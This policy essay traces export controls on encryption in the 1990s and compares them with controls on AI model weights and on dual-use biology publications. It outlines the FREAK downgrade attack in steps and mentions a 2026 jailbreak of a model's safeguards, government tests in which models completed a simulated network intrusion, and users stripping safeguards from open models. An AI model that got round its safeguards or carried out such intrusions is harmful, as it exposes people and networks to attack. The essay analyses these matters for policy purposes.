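The ease of copying encryption software made the controls look absurd but did not end them. PGP was free and available worldwide for more than eight years before the rule of 2000, but few people used it in that time because it was hard to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, recalled that the agency expected criminals and hobbyists to write their own encryption and make mistakes it could exploit. It worried about large companies building good encryption into products that everyone used. Copying alone would have defeated a policy of keeping encryption from determined people, but it did much less damage to the policy of keeping most of the world's traffic readable.

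Foreign products were a bigger threat to that policy. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999), a George Washington University survey, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. The survey also found 512 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products. One German firm, Brokat, had won half of the European internet banking market after offering stronger encryption than American browsers could.

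An industry lobby group helped pay for that survey, and a count of products is weak evidence of how many people used them or how good they were. In 1996 the National Research Council reviewed brochures and manuals for foreign products and found some bad mistakes, including a British program that accepted a one-character key. The council added that American products were not necessarily better. By 1999 Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products about equal in quality on average. Foreign products were therefore a real alternative by the end of the decade, though probably a weaker one than the count of 805 suggests.

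Commercial demand seems to have influenced officials most. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and online shopping and banking needed encryption that customers would trust. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from the NSA, the White House, industry and campaign groups who were involved in the fight over key escrow. They concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets was probably decisive. Only one interviewee, a former NSA official, denied that industry had much influence. He gave more weight to the court cases and public anger about privacy.

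These memories were more than twenty years old and concerned key escrow more than export limits, although the government had tied the two together. Baker also complained that nobody looked closely at industry's claim that foreigners would refuse American products. Whether or not the claim was true, it changed policy by persuading the officials who set it.

The courts could have ended the controls alone, but no ruling had settled the matter when the government gave way. The White House official who helped run encryption policy said that papers for the president never mentioned the cases, though this recollection covers the years up to 1997, before either appeals court ruled. The administration announced its largest concession four months after Bernstein won on appeal, so lawyers may well have influenced the timing or the generous treatment of source code.

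Allied governments did more to defeat key escrow than to end export controls. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse escrow in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October, which ended any hope of a worldwide escrow system. But in December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use exports, agreed to start reviewing exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. The allies were still helping to control encryption exports a year before the United States stopped trying to control them.

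Of the five causes, commercial demand is the most likely to have ended the controls by itself. Even without foreign rivals, electronic commerce would have made weak encryption increasingly expensive for American businesses, because it left their messages to customers abroad exposed. But the controls would probably have lasted longer, since officials gave way when they did partly because companies could point to a foreign competitor ready to take the sale.

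### What the controls achieved and what they cost

The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. Its evidence was that American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign firms sold general software with good encryption built in. But the council acknowledged that most Americans didn't use encryption either, though no law stopped them, so ignorance and inconvenience explain part of the delay. The major powers, whose messages the NSA presumably wanted most, wrote their own encryption.

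The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. Making and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold everyone the weak one. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with 128-bit keys in shops and a 40-bit version online. Most Americans downloaded the weak version because it was easier to get. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default, though American customers could replace it if they knew how.

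Some of that weakness remained fifteen years after the rules ended. In the 1990s, engineers had included "export-grade" modes in the protocol that protects web traffic, so that an American server could legally connect to a foreign browser. These modes used 512-bit public keys. Such a key is much weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker can work out the private key by factoring a large number, which is far easier than guessing. The modes had no purpose after 2000, and experts assumed that they had almost disappeared, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Attack of the week* (2015).

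In 2015 researchers showed that many servers still accepted them. Their first attack, called FREAK, works like this:

1. A browser asks a website for a normal, secure connection.
2. An attacker sitting between them changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The website, which still supports the old mode, sends a 512-bit key.
4. A bug makes the browser accept this key although it never asked for one.
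5. The attacker factors the key, then reads or alters what the two send each other.

The last step took a few hours on rented computers, and servers often reused the same key for days. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) cites a scan in which more than 25% of secure web servers still supported the export mode. Most mobile browsers and many desktop ones had the bug.

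The Logjam attack, which Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) made public that May, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it worked even if the browser had no bug. It affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. Many servers shared the same 512-bit number, so an attacker could do most of the computation in advance. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper on the attack, reports that after a week of preparation the researchers could break each connection in about a minute.

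Engineers share the blame because they left dead code in place for years and checked it badly, but they would not have written it without the export rules. The people at risk in 2015 included Americans with modern browsers, whose encryption the policy was not meant to weaken.

### What survives today

The government kept more of its controls than most accounts suggest. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists three remaining parts of the policy: reviews before sale, reports afterwards, and licences for sales to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. In 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), the same office renamed, loosened the rules further by letting companies sell mass-market products with long keys to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review. Since 2021 programmers who publish source code have had to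 notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

Encryption is still on the American and Wassenaar control lists, but the controls are no longer meant to stop the public from getting strong encryption. Some products need a review or a yearly report, and some sales to foreign governments and many exports to embargoed countries need a licence. These rules can work because they apply to companies that sell identifiable products to identifiable customers.

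### Does the lesson apply to AI models?

In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) draw the usual lesson that export controls struggle against software that anyone can copy at almost no cost, and they think open-weight models raise the same problem. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already noted that AI and cryptography both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms instead of objects, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them.

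The lesson holds for published copies. A model's weights are much larger than PGP, but anyone with a fast connection can still send them abroad. A country that banned the export of a model already on public servers would repeat the diskette episode. It would also have less influence over the market than the United States had in the 1990s. American controls slowed the spread of encryption everywhere because most of the world bought American software, whereas most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

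Three differences weaken the parallel when the question is whether to publish a model in the first place.

Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, though it can also hide a crime. An AI model can itself carry out part of a cyberattack. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test by British and American government institutes on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The network was weakly defended, and models also help defenders find flaws, so the test doesn't prove that attackers gain more than defenders, but it does show that models pose a kind of harm that encryption never did.

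In 1992 the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for criminals. Strong encryption is now on almost every phone, and most governments have decided to tolerate it. Police can still search devices, question witnesses and see who called whom. Intelligence agencies also found ways around it. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme that included planting weaknesses in commercial products. Baker argues that the agency's warnings were right and that the worst consequences are only now appearing. But whatever harm encryption did came gradually, and governments had time to adapt, which they might not have if an AI model helped someone start an epidemic.

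One programmer could write PGP, and Junger wrote a simple encryption program as a teaching example, but very few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for each of the leading training programmes of 2026. A government that wants to examine models before release therefore has perhaps a few dozen developers to deal with, whereas stopping strong encryption at its source would have required watching every competent programmer.

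Once one developer publishes a model, nobody else has to pay to train it, which gives people who think the parallel holds a good answer to the point about cost. Gomes argues that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, so governments should focus on hardware instead. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) reports a similar argument by the researcher Flynn, who expected people to evade export controls on general-purpose models in the same ways they pirate software. Training costs also fall. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a developer in 2026 could spend less than ten million dollars to reproduce a 2023 model that cost tens of millions to train.

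They can also point out that officials in the 1990s were just as sure that disaster was coming, and that the controls mainly harmed honest users. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* warns of the same result for AI. To exclude foreigners, a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open release without addressing misuse at home. The article proposes that developers assess each model before release and restrict the riskiest, such as one that could help design a biological weapon, to vetted researchers.

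That proposal is consistent with the history. Export controls completely failed to keep encryption from people who sought it out, but worked fairly well on everyone who accepted the default. This suited the NSA, which wanted to read as much traffic as possible and could tolerate missing some. The same result would suit AI policy much less, because once a dangerous model is public, a few determined people could do serious damage with it even if millions of others used a weaker one.

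Delay is also more useful for AI than it was for encryption. In the 1990s, every year of delay left businesses and private citizens with weaker protection. When a developer holds back a model that is good at finding software flaws from general release, defenders can use it to repair those flaws first, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. A six-month delay could therefore help even if another developer then publishes an equally capable model.

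## Export controls on model weights and the exemption for what is already published

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US Commerce Department's rules for exporting dual-use goods, software and technology, do not apply to most "published" material. The exemption, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough to qualify.

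The exemption also covers the act of publishing. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contained official guidance for researchers that the EAR did not cover technology if the transaction itself would make it public. An American company can therefore normally upload a model's weights to Hugging Face without a licence, even though people in Beijing can then download them. If the company instead sent the unpublished weights only to a customer in Beijing, the rules would apply and it might need a licence.

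Exempting published model weights from export controls is odd if the aim is to keep a dangerous model from a rival, because giving the model to everyone is legally safer than selling it to one buyer. The exemption makes more sense for scientific papers and textbooks. Licensing cannot keep facts secret once they are in libraries, and making scientists ask permission to publish would be censorship.

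### The rule of January 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which covered chips and model weights. It put some weights in a new category, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, officials wanted the weights of the most advanced American models stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions". Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

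The control applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A common way to estimate that number is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

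Gomes points out that the rule did not cover published weights, however large the model. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one. This was consistent, since there is no point in restricting a model when a better one is freely available. But it meant that a foreign developer could narrow the American controls by publishing a stronger model.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a subsequent policy of not enforcing the rule, so the control on weights had little or no practical effect. Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025) found that the remaining controls on AI software covered only niche, closed-weight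 systems.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

A year later the same administration used export law against two models that nobody could download. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was essentially Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards added, because Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the letter, which ordered the company to suspend access to two of its models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) mentions a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

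The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Officials were reacting to reports that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other models shared it. At a congressional hearing covered by S&P Global, the head of the department's export control bureau would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the concern, as the *Wall Street Journal* had reported. He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

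On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The order's legal basis was shaky. The department relied on its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that both uses depended on the new claim that letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of software used remotely. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.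 Rozenshtein nevertheless found the authority plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the order was withdrawn without settling who was right.

The order worked because the models were hosted. Anthropic held the weights and ran the servers, so a single letter to the company ended access everywhere. The order was also crude, because Americans lost access too.

The same order could not have controlled copies of a model that people had already downloaded. According to an article in Lawfare, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter, under a licence that lets anyone download and reuse it. If an American company had published that model, the military-intelligence rule would probably not have applied, because it covers only items "subject to the EAR", which published software generally is not. Even if the department had found another legal basis, the company could not have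 recalled the downloaded copies.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. This is only partly convincing, because the department got extra safeguards before it reversed the order, which may therefore have succeeded as a bargaining tool. Open models were also still months behind on hacking that summer.

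### What Washington and Beijing have done since July

In late July, US official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, of large-scale "distillation" (training a model on another model's outputs), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought at the time that some Chinese companies seemed certain to be added to the list. But by mid-October the government had listed none of them over distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

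The Entity List would be a poor tool for stopping downloads. It requires Americans to get a licence before they export to a listed company. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get chips and software, and so to train its next model, but would not by itself forbid Americans from downloading its current one.

The US government began reviewing new American models before release. In June, one developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to partners whose names it had shared with officials. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The government had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

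The table separates what is in force from what politicians have only proposed.

| Measure | Last reported status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | Requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to them |
| Review of new American models | Operating in October, with no published rules | Gives officials a say before release |
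| Sanctions or Entity List | Threatened in July, no action by mid-October | Would restrict dealings with Chinese developers |
| China FIREWALL Act | House bill, introduced 1 October | Would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Proposal in October | Would keep Chinese models, and models derived from them, out of the Defense Department |
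| Chinese export limits on open weights | Reportedly under discussion in July | Could stop future releases |

Neither bill would stop a private company or citizen from using Kimi K3.1 Pro. The bills might still discourage some, since a company that sells software to the government would have to keep Chinese models out of that software.

Beijing has more direct power over the leading open models because their developers are in China. It set a precedent in 2020 by adding recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports while the United States was trying to force a sale of TikTok. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights, so it must have judged the risk of the releases so far acceptable. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness" but also called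 for security and control.

Open releases bring Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad, and let others run the models on their own hardware when chips are short in China. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, since the state already watches its internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could. Neither government has stopped the releases so far, and both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo came out after these discussions began.

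### Gun files that stay controlled

The exemption for published software is a regulation, so the Commerce Department can narrow it. It did so in 2020 for computer files that tell a 3D printer or similar machine how to make a gun or its frame. Files that are ready for the machine to use remain under export control even after someone posts them online.

This exception came out of a long fight with Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by the activist Cody Wilson. In May 2013 it posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic single-shot pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department, which then controlled gun exports, told the company to take the files down. The company complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

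Defense Distributed sued in 2015, claiming a free-speech right to publish. In 2016 an appeals court voted two to one against letting it post the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that if allowing publication turned out to be a mistake, nobody could take the files back. In 2018 the first Trump administration settled and agreed to allow publication. Eight states and the District of Columbia immediately sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan.

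When the government moved control of most gun exports to the Commerce Department in 2020, the new rule kept export controls on gun files. States that wanted the stricter State Department rules sued again, but in 2021 an appeals court held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing the move. None of these rulings decided whether a gun file is speech.

The control probably did little to reduce access. The Liberator files have remained online, and because the rule restricts only exports, it does not stop Americans from sharing files with one another at home. A man in Germany released the best-known later design, the FGC-9, in 2020, and rebels in Myanmar built it in quantity. But the legal risk probably kept some files off mainstream sites, which limits access for people who would not look much further, though no one has measured how many such people there are.

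The department could write a similar exception for model weights above some level of danger. Removing files from the main hosting sites might matter even more for weights than for guns, because a gun file is small enough to email, while Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.5 terabytes. But file-sharing networks can carry very large files, and in 2023 people used one to spread the leaked weights of Meta's first Llama model. The rule would also have little effect on a developer in China, just as the gun rule had little effect on a designer in Germany.

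### Are weights speech?

A rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing would soon face a First Amendment challenge. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, two appeals courts treated source code as speech, partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read three trillion weights that way, and most people download weights to run them. But some researchers publish weights so that others can study how a model works, and language models produce text.

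Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This conclusion suits Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI. Even so, they treat a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, meaning censorship in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system. That is prudent, since a single adverse ruling could strike down a system without them.

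Courts may well decide that weights are both speech and function. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs was speech, but that the law could forbid posting it because the ban was aimed at what the code did. Such a ban must serve a substantial government interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing an epidemic is plainly a substantial interest. A ban on all large open models would probably restrict too much speech, while a ban on models that had given serious help with biological weapons in tests would have a better chance of being upheld.

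Licensing raises a further problem, because officials can suppress speech simply by delaying. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out protections that a rule for weights might also need:

- Officials must decide within a short, fixed time.
- If they want to refuse, they must go to court and prove their case.
- The court must rule promptly.

Later cases also require definite standards, so that officials cannot show favouritism. Courts apply the timing rules less strictly when a licence does not depend on the content of the speech, and the government would surely argue that a licence for weights does not. The June letter would be a bad template either way, because it was secret, rested on no published test and had no end date. Export decisions are also exempt from most ordinary court review, so a licensing system that met these conditions might need a new law from Congress.

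A ban on Chinese models would raise similar questions. The emergency-powers law behind many Treasury sanctions does not let the government block imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that limit to stop an attempt to ban TikTok. Users of Moonshot's models could argue that weights are informational materials too. But in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok that Congress had passed on national security grounds, so a statute banning the models would probably survive a court challenge more easily than a Treasury order.

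### Controlling something other than the file

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, now works at the Law Reform Institute.

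Computing is one candidate, and the US government has gone furthest there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule covers data centres serving companies headquartered in China, even if the chips are elsewhere. Renting chips abroad had been a way around the limits on buying them. The rule applies before anyone has trained a model, so it does not depend on recovering copies. It also avoids most of the free-speech problem, because renting out a chip is not publishing.

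A model's answers are another possible point of control. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, Khawam and Schnabel argue that export law already applies to controlled information in a model's output. If a company's chatbot gives a foreign customer restricted weapons data, the company may have exported it illegally. This could apply to an American firm that hosts a Chinese open model as well as to Anthropic. It would not cover someone who runs the model at home, because the answer never crosses a border.

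Opponents doubt that any such control achieves its aim. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot build a leading model, so they would build on Chinese ones instead. Hedlin wants the United States to compete by developing safer open models.

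That alternative has some merit because some Chinese models have weak safeguards. CNAS (2026) cites American government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But users can remove an American model's safeguards too, so those safeguards mainly help with people who would not bother to remove them. Tech Policy Press' *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks before release.

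These objections are strong against a rule that restricts only American publication, since the best open models come from China, but weaker against limits on computing, which affect the Chinese developers directly. The head start that defenders got from Claude Mythos Preview also suggests that ease of use matters more than the R Street Institute's question implies.

Limits on computing power work only while Chinese companies need American-designed chips. They also give those companies another reason to publish model weights, because a developer without enough chips to serve its customers can let the customers run the model themselves.

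## Attempts to hold back biology papers that had already circulated

Export law mostly exempts published research, so anyone who wants to withhold a dangerous finding has to act before it is published. Biologists, journals and governments have tried this several times since 2005, usually after others had already heard or read the results.

They have three options, and each stops working at a different moment.

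| Restraint | When it can still succeed | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Not doing the work | Before the experiment, ideally when someone decides whether to pay for it | Another laboratory does it anyway |
| Not publishing it | While only the researchers and a few people they trust know the results | A talk, a leaked draft, or simply the news that the thing is possible |
| Publishing part of it (redaction) | While outsiders lack the missing details and cannot work them out | Experts fill the gap from methods that are already public |

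### Bird flu, 2011–12

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two research groups found that altered versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in some of the same ways people do. Ron Fouchier led one group, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. Their results were a warning that the virus might evolve to cause a pandemic, and critics feared the results might also help someone start one.

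Fouchier described his findings at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, "although not in complete detail", as his group later wrote in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012). He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped fund both studies, asked a committee of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review them. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, eight members received the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them afterwards. The review soon expanded to include the rest of the 22 voting members and two dozen others, and took five and a half weeks.

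On 20 December the government passed on the board's unanimous advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board called its recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The government's request was not binding, according to the official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Officials promised to find a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

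A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted about a year and, unlike redaction, did not depend on keeping anything secret.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to read the full and redacted versions of the papers. They concluded that redaction was "not viable". The methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. No one had a system for sending the details to health laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential.

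The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, that the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that secrecy would damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could be misused immediately, and that the health benefits would come slowly because existing surveillance was too poor to make use of the findings.

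Richards's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that one board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) about how it had run the meeting. The reversal is therefore hard to interpret. The researchers had clarified their results, which may have shown that the initial alarm was excessive, but the board also knew by then that there was no workable system for redaction.

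### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed a licence from the Dutch government before he could send the final paper to *Science*, a requirement no European government had imposed before. European rules require a licence to send some dual-use technology outside the European Union but exempt basic scientific research. Dutch officials decided that his work was applied research. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, they saw the licence as their only instrument.

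Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, then did so under protest. He could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June, nine months after the Malta conference. By then, MDedge noted, much of the content was fairly well known.

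The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to require a licence. An appeals court annulled that ruling in mid-2015 because Fouchier had applied for and received his licence, leaving nothing to decide. This left it unclear whether a European government can demand a licence for such a paper. The Dutch government could have blocked Fouchier's paper for a few weeks, but it had no power over Kawaoka's paper or over what people had learned in Malta.

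### Milk, botulism and horsepox

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote a paper estimating the harm that terrorists could do by putting botulinum toxin in the American milk supply. The US health department called it "a road map for terrorists" and asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish it. By then, according to the news report *Feds*, journalists had downloaded advance copies, and their calls to another agency had alerted the department.

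The journal waited about four weeks and then published the paper without substantive changes (Check, 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*). The delay gave officials time to make their case to the journal's editors, but in the end it kept nothing from the public and turned a technical paper into national news. The publicity may also have made the dairy industry take the problem more seriously.

In 2013, a team at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sick baby, which they believed existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They decided themselves to withhold its genetic sequence so that nobody could make the toxin before a treatment existed, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. The journal agreed and planned to add the sequence once there was an antitoxin. Korch (2014), in *Clarification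 Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, denied that the government had recommended withholding the sequence.

In principle the redaction came at the right time, because outsiders did not yet have the sequence. But withholding it also made the team's claim harder to check. The sequence became public a little over a year later, and government and university scientists found that an existing antitoxin worked against the toxin, making it less of a threat than the first report had suggested. The delay therefore protected people from a smaller danger than the team believed, while the announcement of an untreatable poison drew attention around the world.

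The horsepox dispute was about whether to publish at all. Horsepox is an extinct virus that does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions before vaccination eradicated it. Researchers at the University of Alberta told a WHO committee in 2016 that they had recreated horsepox (Berger 2024). Two journals rejected their paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, after the publisher's committee on dual-use research unanimously approved it.

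Governments had more than a year between the WHO meeting and publication to prepare, but they passed no general law on screening DNA orders in that time. News of the project's success was already public and may have mattered as much as the methods. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) wrote that, given their result, probably no virus was beyond the reach of synthetic biology, a conclusion that leaving details out of the horsepox paper could not have hidden.

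### How much can one paper add?

David Evans, who led the horsepox work, defended the paper by saying that it described only what was well known in the field. Inglesby (2018) argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the paper still lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox. Both can be right, because specialists may know every method in a paper while a less experienced person gains a good deal from seeing which ones work together. In the *Progressive* case, the government had made a similar argument about combining public facts. The argument needs limits, however, because almost any useful biology paper makes something easier for somebody.

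Secrecy also slows defence. Vaccine makers, doctors and surveillance laboratories may need the same details as attackers, and they far outnumber them. The botulinum case is fairly good evidence for this, since wider access helped to correct a frightening mistake. The H5N1 case is weaker evidence, because the dissenters reasonably argued that laboratories were poorly equipped to use the findings quickly.

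A trusted channel would ease the conflict by giving the details only to people who need them. The WHO group listed the questions to settle before setting one up, including who qualifies, who decides, how to send the information securely, and whether recipients would keep it confidential. Details cut from a paper may also lose export law's exemption for published research, so sending them to a foreign laboratory could require a licence. It is hard to build such a channel in the few weeks before a journal goes to press. The American board divided over Fouchier's paper, but both sides agreed that a channel was badly needed.

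All these disputes also drew attention to the papers. Nobody has linked an attack to any of them, but that is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because biological attacks are rare anyway.

### American policy moves to the start of the work

The board concluded in 2012 that officials should identify risky research well before a manuscript is ready. American policy has mostly moved in that direction. Also in 2012, the government introduced regular reviews of certain federally funded projects. In 2014 it paused new funding for "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it allowed such funding again, subject to case-by-case review.

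In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter rules, but the deadlines passed without them (Reason, 2025). The new policy came out on 28 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and adds independent assessments of other risky projects, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Earlier rules relied on a limited list of germs, whereas the new policy is based on the work's possible consequences (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). The drafters of the chemical weapons treaty also moved from a list to a broader test, although their test was based on purpose and this one is based on the likely result of the research.

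Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists some of the seven outcomes that count as dangerous. These include making a germ spread more easily, which was the issue with H5N1, and recreating an extinct germ, as the horsepox team did. But a funding ban does little to restrict research in Canada or work funded by a private company. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that a ban could also leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks.

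The White House policy sets up a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in hazardous biology, including research done entirely on computers, but does not ban that use, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### The LLaMA leak

The closest AI parallel to these papers is LLaMA, a language model Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, roughly the trusted channel the WHO group had wanted for H5N1. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the files spread through file-sharing networks. CyberScoop reported that someone asked Meta, on the company's GitHub page, to add a link to the leaked copy.

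On 20 March, Meta sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, about a project that helped people download the model. GitHub (2023) applied the complaint to all 403 linked copies of the project, but this only made the weights a little harder to find on one website. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) describes a June letter in which two US senators criticised Meta's vetting as minimal. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

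The restriction on LLaMA lasted about a week, and the leak made the model famous. The leak apparently did little harm, but LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so this is poor evidence of what would happen if the weights of a model like Claude Mythos Preview leaked. Sharing weights with trusted recipients is also riskier than sharing a paper's missing details with them, because every recipient gets the complete working product. A developer can avoid this by letting vetted researchers use the model on its own servers.

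### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

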